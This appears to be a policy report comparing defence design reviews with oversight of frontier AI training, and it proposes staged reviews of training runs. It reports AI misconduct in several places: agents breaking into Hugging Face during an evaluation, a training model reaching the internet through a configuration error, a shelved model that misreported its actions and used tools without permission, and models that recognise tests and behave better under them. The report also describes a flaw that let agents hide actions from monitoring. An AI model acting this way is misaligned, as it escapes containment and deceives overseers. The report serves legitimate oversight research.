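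More data would not have solved every problem. In 2017 the Inspector General found that both ULA and SpaceX fell short on quality assurance, even though ULA's contract gave the government far more information than SpaceX's did.

### Why the company opened its records

SpaceX showed the Air Force its records because it wanted the Air Force as a customer. A government can therefore obtain deep insight into a design it neither owns nor paid to develop if the company expects business in return. How much oversight the company will accept depends on how much that business is worth to it. One new competitor told GAO that it would have considered not bidding if the Air Force had required DoD-approved business systems. GAO could not determine whether the company would have declined to bid, but the Air Force had dropped the requirement partly to avoid that risk.

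The Air Force could refuse to put its own satellites on Falcon 9, but certification gave it no power to stop SpaceX from launching the rocket for other customers. Its threat to refuse was also weaker than it looked, because the Pentagon badly wanted a second supplier and Congress wanted an alternative to the Russian engine. An AI developer with plenty of private customers would have less reason than SpaceX to accept such a review, unless the government could offer or withhold something else the developer needed.

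## Checks that already apply during frontier AI training

Governments have no development contract for frontier AI in which to require design reviews, so they have relied on a few laws and on the AI companies' own promises. As of December 2026, most of these checks take effect when a company releases a model or starts using it internally. Few cover training, and none in the United States allows an outsider to stop a training run.

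### The reporting duty of 2023

For about a year, the US government required reports on training itself. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from any company training, or intending to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was $10^{23}$. Companies had to report their training plans, their protections against theft, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

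A training run on 100,000 chips, each sustaining $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, would pass $10^{26}$ operations after about 29 days. It would pass $10^{25}$, the European Union's threshold, after about three days.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president steer industry toward defense needs. Section 705 of the Act allows the government to demand information from companies for that purpose, by regulation or subpoena, even if it isn't buying anything from them. The Air Force, by contrast, was able to see inside SpaceX because SpaceX wanted its business. Critics objected that Congress had not written the law for commercial software outside an emergency.

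Commerce began collecting information in 2024, and that September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct. Congress had never enacted the reporting requirement, so the president could end it without Congress. While the requirement was in force, Commerce could pursue a company that failed to report, but the order gave it no authority to halt a training run because of what a report contained.

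### What Anthropic dropped and what it kept

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

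Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives the reason: if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay development in two situations:

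- It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs.

The first situation is unlikely because several companies are close together at the frontier. The second depends on information about competitors that Anthropic may not have. The company also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

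The rewrite also changed what starts an assessment. Under version 2.0, an assessment was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute (raw computing power multiplied by gains in efficiency) or after six months of post-training improvements, so training alone could trigger one. Now Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers released models, plus internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than models in earlier reports. Between reports, the company must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal one poses significantly greater risks of those kinds. A half-trained model that nobody is using yet does not trigger a report or an analysis.

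Each Risk Report covers test results, safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. In defense acquisition, this would be like making the contractor's chief executive the milestone decision authority. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, normally learn of the decision afterward. The report needs their approval only if the case for proceeding depends heavily on the risks that other companies already create.

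An outside review is mandatory when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge it. The trust approves the choice of reviewer. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version and is asked to comment publicly within 30 days, but can't block anything.

GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, though it adds that the effect will depend on implementation and on how other companies react. Congress could have made a similar argument when it replaced the Milestone B certifications with factors to consider. In both cases, outsiders lost a fixed standard they could hold someone to. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin also criticizes the separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with the law because it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment,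 according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### Crossing a threshold in November

A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. If progress had been equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute each year, the doubled rate would be $9^2$, or 81-fold, a year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that AI tools don't meet the threshold if they only keep overall progress from slowing.

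Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold takes judgment. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgments than it would like. In November METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out 16 weeks after the date it assessed, too late to inform a decision about those models.

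METR had extensive access to internal data, but according to its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore learn METR's conclusion but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

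Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the determination on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A technical report dated the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, but the mandatory outside review depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, so it isn't clear that the November determination triggers one. The gap has mattered little so far because Anthropic had already invited METR in.

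On November 30 Anthropic added a check that applies between models. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters report. Chief executive Dario Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the essay that announced the wait, and he said the company might lengthen it. The wait gives evaluators time, but as reported, the model doesn't have to pass any test before the wait ends.

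### OpenAI's framework and its safety-case proposal

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of them, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model. At "Critical", it also needs them during development, so this rule can affect a training run. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI publishes the main test results when it releases a model.

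In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California and EU law. It covers released models and, in some cases, models in internal use, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, including for internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

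OpenAI went further in September and proposed that safety cases should precede frontier reinforcement-learning runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe. The review would come before the model gains the practical skills that reinforcement learning adds, so reviewers would have to rely on predictions, earlier tests and the planned safeguards, as they do at a PDR.

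If OpenAI's own leaders decide whether to accept the case, the proposal adds a written argument to a decision they already make. An outside body with the right to reject the case would have real oversight of training, which no outsider has under the company's current framework.

### Government testers and the White House accord

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, under voluntary arrangements, and the two have tested some models together. They examine what a nearly finished model can do and report their findings to the developer, and some results become public. Companies don't need approval from either institute.

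An executive order of June 2, 2026 gave the US government a somewhat larger role. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a government-managed review window before release. The window could last up to 30 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Agencies had until August 1 to design the framework, which is voluntary for companies (Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The order explicitly does not authorize licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements (Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). The review comes after most of the training, and the public will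 probably see little of the results because the benchmarks are classified.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 does mention training. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies commit to:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment;
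- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent board committee that receives the findings and ensures that the company fixes problems.

The accord sets no date or training stage for the audit. It also doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company's auditor may therefore examine far more than another's. The accord is voluntary and the findings go to the company's board, so a company that ignored them would answer mainly to its own directors. Some of the companies have separately pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with continuing access. The signatories accept that the government might later make the accord's steps law.

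### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it.

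These companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models the public hasn't seen. The companies write these summaries themselves, and the law doesn't give the state access to the models or logs behind them. Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation but can't order a company to stop training because a model looks dangerous.

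New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar disclosure duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The bill that the legislature first passed would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers and the governor dropped that ban when they agreed on the final version. Illinois also has a law on frontier developers.

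Congress could override some of these rules. In June, the law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily preempt certain state AI laws. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft, which leaked. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the draft aims to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment. That would be a real power to stop a model, though Calvin thinks the draft sets an enormously high bar for using it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since outlined broader legislation, including limits on how fast AI systems may improve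 their successors.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a duty that begins with training. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The 60-day run in the earlier example passes the threshold on its third day, but the company knows before the run starts that this will happen. The two weeks begin when the company knows, so the notice may arrive before training begins.

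A code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. Signatories must write a safety framework and confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The framework must define trigger points during the model's life, such as an amount of training compute, a date or a stage of development, at which the company runs lighter evaluations. These are review points as this report uses the term, and some can fall in the middle of a training run. But the company chooses their spacing, runs the tests and doesn't need the Commission's permission to continue.

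The Commission's AI Office receives the framework, and then a full report on the model by the time the company puts it on the EU market. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both remain subject to the Act.

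The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are stronger than anything in US law, but they are powers over the market, so a developer could keep training a model that it had withdrawn from Europe. A model used only internally might fall outside the rules.

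The table sets out what each arrangement gives people outside the company, with the 2023 order included for comparison.

| Arrangement | What triggers it | Insight: what outsiders see | Oversight: what outsiders can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Every 3–6 months; some new models | Redacted public reports; a fuller version for any outside reviewer | Nothing; the trust must approve some reports |
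| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A model nears or reaches a risk level | Published test results | Nothing |
| OpenAI's safety-case proposal | A planned frontier reinforcement-learning run | Depends on who receives the case | Nothing unless an outside body can refuse it |
| US and UK testing agreements | A major model nears release | Government testers use the model | Nothing |
| June 2026 executive order | A model with advanced cyber abilities nears release | Results on classified benchmarks, if the company takes part | Nothing |
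| White House accord | No set event | An auditor's view of the company's controls | Nothing; the board oversees fixes |
| California law | Release, incidents and a quarterly summary | Public reports; confidential summaries for the state | Nothing; fines for violations |
| New York law, from 2027 | Release and incidents | Public disclosures and incident reports | Nothing; fines for violations |
| EU AI Act and code | $10^{25}$ operations; trigger points; sale in the EU | Notice to the Commission, then the framework and model report | Sale in the EU, but not training |
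| 2023 executive order (revoked) | A planned or current run above $10^{26}$ operations | Training plans, security measures and test results for Commerce | Nothing |

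## Applying milestones and design reviews to a training run

A government could review a training run at planned points, as DoD does with a weapon in development, instead of waiting until the model is ready for use. Researchers and AI companies have already proposed parts of such a scheme.

### Existing proposals for staged reviews

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes requirements that would tighten in stages for companies planning a training run above a compute threshold. At first, a company would only have to notify the government before the run. As the risks grow, it would have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence on the model's expected abilities, its security and the planned tests. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches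 and some high-risk biology experiments. Belfield also describes stricter security, data center audits, and a regulator's decision on release that would depend on independent tests. Evaluators could also run tests during training. Belfield expects little extra burden, because companies already assess risks when they plan something so expensive.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) similarly proposes that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counts training and fine-tuning as development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early company policies and found that they typically schedule tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, with conditions for halting.

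OpenAI now has the most detailed self-imposed stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. For reinforcement learning, the company is implementing the guidelines it published in September. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. The training team writes a safety case, someone else looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent report, and the team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

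Those vetoes are stronger than a majority vote, but only OpenAI employees hold them. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November would involve outsiders. It would require risk assessments before companies train or deploy powerful models, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Government agencies or licensed third parties would run the mandatory tests, and the law could block training or use if a model's abilities passed set limits without matching safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

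OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a related proposal within hours. Under it, companies would have to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of ability. The two left open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

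Some critics reject staged permission altogether. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that safety experts think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Reviews can't settle that dispute, because they rest on the assumption that some runs are safe enough to allow.

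### A scheme with five review points

The scheme in the table combines these proposals. Nobody has adopted it. The choice of five points, how they match DoD's reviews, who decides at each one, and the numbers in the worked example are new in this report and untested.

| Review point | DoD model | Evidence needed to start | Question | Possible decisions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training review | PDR and Milestone B | Plan for compute and data; forecast of abilities from smaller runs; outside test of security | Could the company control the most capable model this run might plausibly produce? | Approve; approve a smaller run; defer | Government official |
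| Mid-run check, repeated during pre-training | "Delta" PDR, held when a baseline changes | Tests of saved copies of the model; log of security incidents | Is the model still within the forecast? | Continue; pause; reopen the pre-training review | Company's safety chief |
| Tools review, before reinforcement learning with tools | CDR | Safety case and dissent report; results of attempts to break containment; working monitor and stop control | Will containment hold a model that can act? | Start; start with fewer tools; refuse | Government official |
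| Internal-use review, before internal deployment | Milestone C | Behavior tests, compared with the previous model; how often the model recognizes tests; plan for monitoring staff use | Can staff safely give the model real work? | Allow; allow for some teams; return to training | Company's chief executive; the official has five working days to object |
| Release review | Decision to go beyond low-rate production | Independent test results; record of internal use; safeguards against misuse | Is the model safe enough for people the company can't supervise? | Release; release in stages; withhold | Government official |

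The official would be a government appointee who can refuse permission, like a milestone decision authority. No such official exists for AI in the United States, and the legal basis for one is a separate problem. The official would decide at the three points where a mistake would be hardest to undo. The company would decide at the other two, which come up too often for a government office to handle. Embedded evaluators would send their own assessment of those two points directly to the official, much as DoD's engineers do after a preliminary design review.

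Suppose a company plans to pre-train a model on 100,000 chips for 60 days, using about $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Its smaller runs suggest that the finished model will solve about 45 percent of a set of hard hacking tasks. Outside engineers judge that the company's protections would be adequate for a model that solves up to 60 percent. By the formula for the radar's weight and power, the margin is 25 percent:

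$$\text{margin} = \frac{60 - 45}{60} = 0.25$$

If the official requires a margin of at least 20 percent at this stage, the run can start. If the forecast were 55 percent, the margin would be only 8 percent, and the company would have to strengthen its protections or plan a smaller run.

The mid-run check tests whether the forecast was right. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to test for dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post that summarized it. Testers would first train a copy of the model further on the dangerous task, which helps bring out abilities that a half-trained model doesn't show.

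Testing only when cumulative compute doubles is a poor schedule. If the tests start at $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, they fall on about days 7, 14, 29 and 58, so nobody tests the model for most of the second half of the run. Adding a test every ten days would close that gap. Evaluators can test a saved copy on other chips while the run continues, so a good result doesn't delay training. If tests of the day 30 copy raise the forecast for the finished model to 57 percent, the margin falls to 5 percent. The company then has to pause or improve its protections and tell the official, who can reopen the original approval.

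The tools review matters most for preventing accidents, because the model is about to start taking actions. Until then it has mostly predicted text, but with tools it may run code, search files and send requests over a network. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, isolates them in restricted software environments called sandboxes, and has its strongest models try to get out. The scheme would include the results of such attempts in the evidence, because a written description of a sandbox can't show whether it works. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. An official could ask to see that control used before the run starts.

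Internal deployment resembles low-rate production, in which the military buys a few units and learns from them before buying hundreds. The company's staff can give the model access to the internet and internal code, so the company starts with a few teams and observes how the model behaves. The record of that use becomes evidence for the release review. A company can't take back a model's parameters once it publishes them, so the official should ask for more evidence before that kind of release than before the release of an app that the company can switch off.

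### The July break-in

In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Reviews depend on tests like this one, so a scheme that treated testing only as a source of evidence would have missed the danger.

The tools review could have caught the problem if it had also covered evaluations in which a model uses tools. DCMA's flight representatives, who approve contractors' test flights, are a precedent for this. The review would have needed evidence that agents at least as capable as those in the evaluation had tried to break the test environment. It would also have needed evidence that a monitor outside the sandbox could see the agents' actions and that someone would respond to its alerts. OpenAI has since concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone.

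A document review would probably have approved the test, since the company believed the environment was secure. Outside testers might have done better. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The testers might not have found the weakness behind the break-in, but their review shows that outsiders with access can find serious flaws the company has missed.

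### The September pause

On September 20, a model in training at OpenAI used a network configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training on October 1.

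Again, only the tools review could have caught this error. Its evidence would have been the exercise OpenAI ran afterward, in which agents attacked the live network settings instead of a copy that might differ from them. The exercise took less than two weeks, so it would have been practical before the run. It might still have missed the error, and someone can introduce a new one the day after a successful review.

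A review point needs a rule for reopening it, as Milestone B has. OpenAI's guidelines, published eight days after the incident, include one. If the company discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new vulnerability, it must start a plan to pause every affected run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

In September OpenAI decided by itself when to resume. Under the scheme, the official would have to approve the restart after evaluators had checked the repairs. DoD likewise requires a new milestone approval after a critical cost breach. The evaluators' check would have had some value, because METR and Redwood said in October that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they had reported.

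### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found the third problem in its own review. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but decided against it after internal tests. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest with users about what it had done than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and worse about pressing on with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models in the September pause.

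In the scheme, this decision belongs to the release review, but the internal-use review could have made it earlier. That review would have needed results from the same behavior tests on both models and a rule, written in advance, that a new model must not do worse than the last one on honesty or on staying within its instructions. The rule would be easy to apply because the previous model's results set the standard, but it would allow a series of models that each match a mediocre predecessor.

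The case is good evidence that a company can hold back a model because of its behavior, but weaker evidence that a company would do so with much more money at stake. GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month, so OpenAI still had a new product to sell. OpenAI also hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so the work before that stage would keep its value and the company would return to the tools review instead of starting again.

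### Abilities that nobody specified

The radar's reviewers could check the design against a requirement of 300 km, but nobody specifies in advance how skilled an AI model must be at hacking. Its developer trains it and then measures what it can do. Belfield bases the trigger for review on compute because governments often learn about a model's abilities only after training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company at first thought Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more evidence and further tests, it concluded that Astra had reached that level.

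The objection is strongest against the pre-training review. A forecast can be wrong, and the company may discover a dangerous skill only when the model already has it. But the reviewers can still specify the safeguards. They can require that an attacker with a stated level of resources could not steal the parameters, or that a stop command works within a minute. These are ordinary engineering requirements that testers can check before training starts. The forecast is then needed only to set the strength of the safeguards, with a margin for error.

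The right size for that margin is hard to determine. If earlier forecasts for a skill missed by up to 10 percentage points, a margin of 15 points between forecast and limit seems reasonable. If a skill once jumped by 40 points between two models, even the largest practical margin may be too small, and oversight would have to rely mainly on the mid-run checks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex behavior emerges at each new level of ability.

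OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which is easier to forecast and indicates how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Companies would use it with other tests to set the limits in Altman and Brockman's proposal. Because engineers can forecast perplexity from smaller runs, an official could set a limit on it before pre-training. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare across companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. For now, perplexity seems more useful for deciding when to examine a model than for judging whether it is safe.

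### Models that recognize tests

Unlike a radar, an AI model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real work, so a test that finds no problems can be misleading.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of the tasks it judges to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests. Evaluators give it 1,000 tests. If it recognizes 30 percent of them, the other 700 should produce about 14 cases of misbehavior, enough to raise concern. If it recognizes 95 percent, only 50 tests can reveal misbehavior, and there is a 36 percent chance that none of them does. In that case, the evaluators would report a perfect score on all 1,000 tests.

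The recognition rate therefore has to be part of the evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set thresholds that block progress. Under the guidelines, automated graders also should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, training could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, and evaluators would lose one of their best ways of noticing when it recognizes a test. A model might still recognize a test without writing that down, so the measured rate is probably a minimum.

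Some evidence doesn't depend on the model's good behavior. A test of whether the sandbox has a route to the internet gives the same result whatever the model intends, as long as the agents attacking the sandbox make a real effort. Evaluators can also examine the training process. OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organizations access to material from that process, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will see training data, flagged behavior and records of interventions, and will judge whether a model could secretly work against its developers. Goodfire will analyze models during training runs, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

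I think a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested weakens the internal-use and release reviews more than the earlier ones, because those two depend most on observed behavior. This is a good reason to introduce a model to real work gradually, with monitoring, even after it has passed every test.

### Training that avoids the threshold

Compute is a convenient trigger for reviews because a company can measure it and knows in advance roughly how much it will use. But abilities can grow without a large run. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without major new training. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that a finished model can also do more if the developer lets it reason longer or attempt a task many times. In Ansari's example, a skill that needs $10^{26}$ training operations when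 a model answers in one pass might need only $10^{24}$ with these methods. Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are still useful as a first screen but can't govern what happens after training.

Three of the five reviews avoid most of this problem because an activity triggers them. A company has to hold a tools review before reinforcement learning with tools, and a review before internal use and before release, however little compute is involved. The scheme would still need to exempt harmless small models. An official could exempt any model that scores well below the current frontier on agreed tests, including some that give it plenty of time to reason.

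A developer might also hide a large run by spreading it over many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated this for sites with ordinary internet connections and no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. One proposed treaty would require registration above that limit.

| Operations | Hardware cost when spread over small sites | Equivalent operations in one well-designed central run |
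|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | $1.6 million | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $10^{25}$ | $31 million | $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ |
| $10^{26}$ | $3.8 billion | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ |

These results extrapolate from published experiments to much larger runs, and new methods may lower the costs. A determined company could probably avoid the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations for a few tens of millions of dollars. To avoid California's, it would need $3.8 billion of hardware and thousands of sites, and the model would be only about as good as one from a centralized run a fifth the size. Hiding a run is therefore realistic for a smaller developer but a poor option for a company trying to lead the field. Such a company also has investors, customers and thousands of employees who might notice.

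Rahman recommends protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips, examining accounts and registering clusters by memory as well as speed. Belfield would allow only companies that submit to oversight to assemble the many advanced chips a frontier run needs. These measures would make the threshold harder to evade, but a scheme like the one above would mainly govern companies that already operate in the open.

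### Reviews that take too long

Defense programs move slowly compared with AI. Sentinel planned to finish its early design reviews before its 2020 approval, and its missile completed CDR in 2026. If the PDR took place as planned, about six years passed between the two reviews. The A-12 reached its CDR faster, 19 months after the contract award. In the previous section's example, effective compute grew ninefold a year, doubling about every 3.8 months. At that rate it would grow 32-fold in 19 months, so any model reviewed on the A-12's schedule would be obsolete before its second review.

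But most of those 19 months went to designing an aircraft. The comparison is less alarming if we count only the review time, which is the part that matters for AI.

| Delay | Example | Growth in effective compute at ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | OpenAI's September pause | 7 percent |
| 14 days | A two-week stop | 9 percent |
| 30 days | The Air Force's deadline for its assessment of a PDR | 20 percent |
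| 6 weeks | Anthropic's delay to its next pre-training run | 29 percent |
| 16 weeks | METR's review of Anthropic's July risk assessment | 96 percent |

A 16-week review finishes nearly one doubling behind, while the findings of a two-week review still apply to the current model. If AI research raises the rate of progress to 81-fold a year, progress over two weeks rises to 18 percent, and reviewers would have to prepare much more of the work before the run reaches them.

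The cost of a two-week stop depends mainly on what the company does with its chips. Suppose that 100,000 chips rent for $2.50 an hour each:

$$100{,}000 \times 336 \text{ hours} \times \$2.50 = \$84 \text{ million}$$

The company loses this much if the chips stand idle, and much less if they can serve customers or run other experiments. If the new model would also bring in an extra $5 billion a year, a two-week delay loses about $190 million in sales, so the whole stop costs at most about $275 million. For an accident that would do $10 billion of damage, the stop breaks even if it lowers the chance of one by about 2.8 percentage points. The prices and the damage are guesses, so the break-even figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

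The main reason for giving the decision to someone outside the company is that the company would pay the whole cost of the stop, while other people would suffer much of the damage from an accident. A common rule would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of caution. According to InfoCom's report on OpenAI's proposal, OpenAI said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it could not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

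The companies have already accepted some delays. Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, 2026). Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent the day he announced the delay, although AI shares were volatile at the time and he made other announcements too.

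If each of the official's three reviews stopped work for two weeks, every model would be held up for six weeks. A company could perhaps bear that once a year but not every month, and OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra within a month of releasing its predecessor. Belfield's 2024 plan assumed that each company would do only one or two frontier runs a year.

The official could avoid most of the delay by holding reviews while other work continues. The pre-training review can take place while engineers prepare the data, and the release review can take place during the weeks when staff are trying the model. Several products built on one base model could share its pre-training review, and each later version would need only a short review of what had changed, like DoD's "delta" reviews. Only the tools review would regularly delay a run that was otherwise ready, and a company could shorten that review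 by testing its containment continuously instead of waiting for the review to begin.

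## Applying data deliverables and resident inspection to AI companies

Under the scheme above, a government official would examine a training run closely only a few times. In defense programs, DoD relies between reviews on documents that the contract requires and on DCMA staff at the plant. AI companies already keep many of the records that such documents would contain, and outside evaluators now work in some of their offices.

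### A status report for a training run

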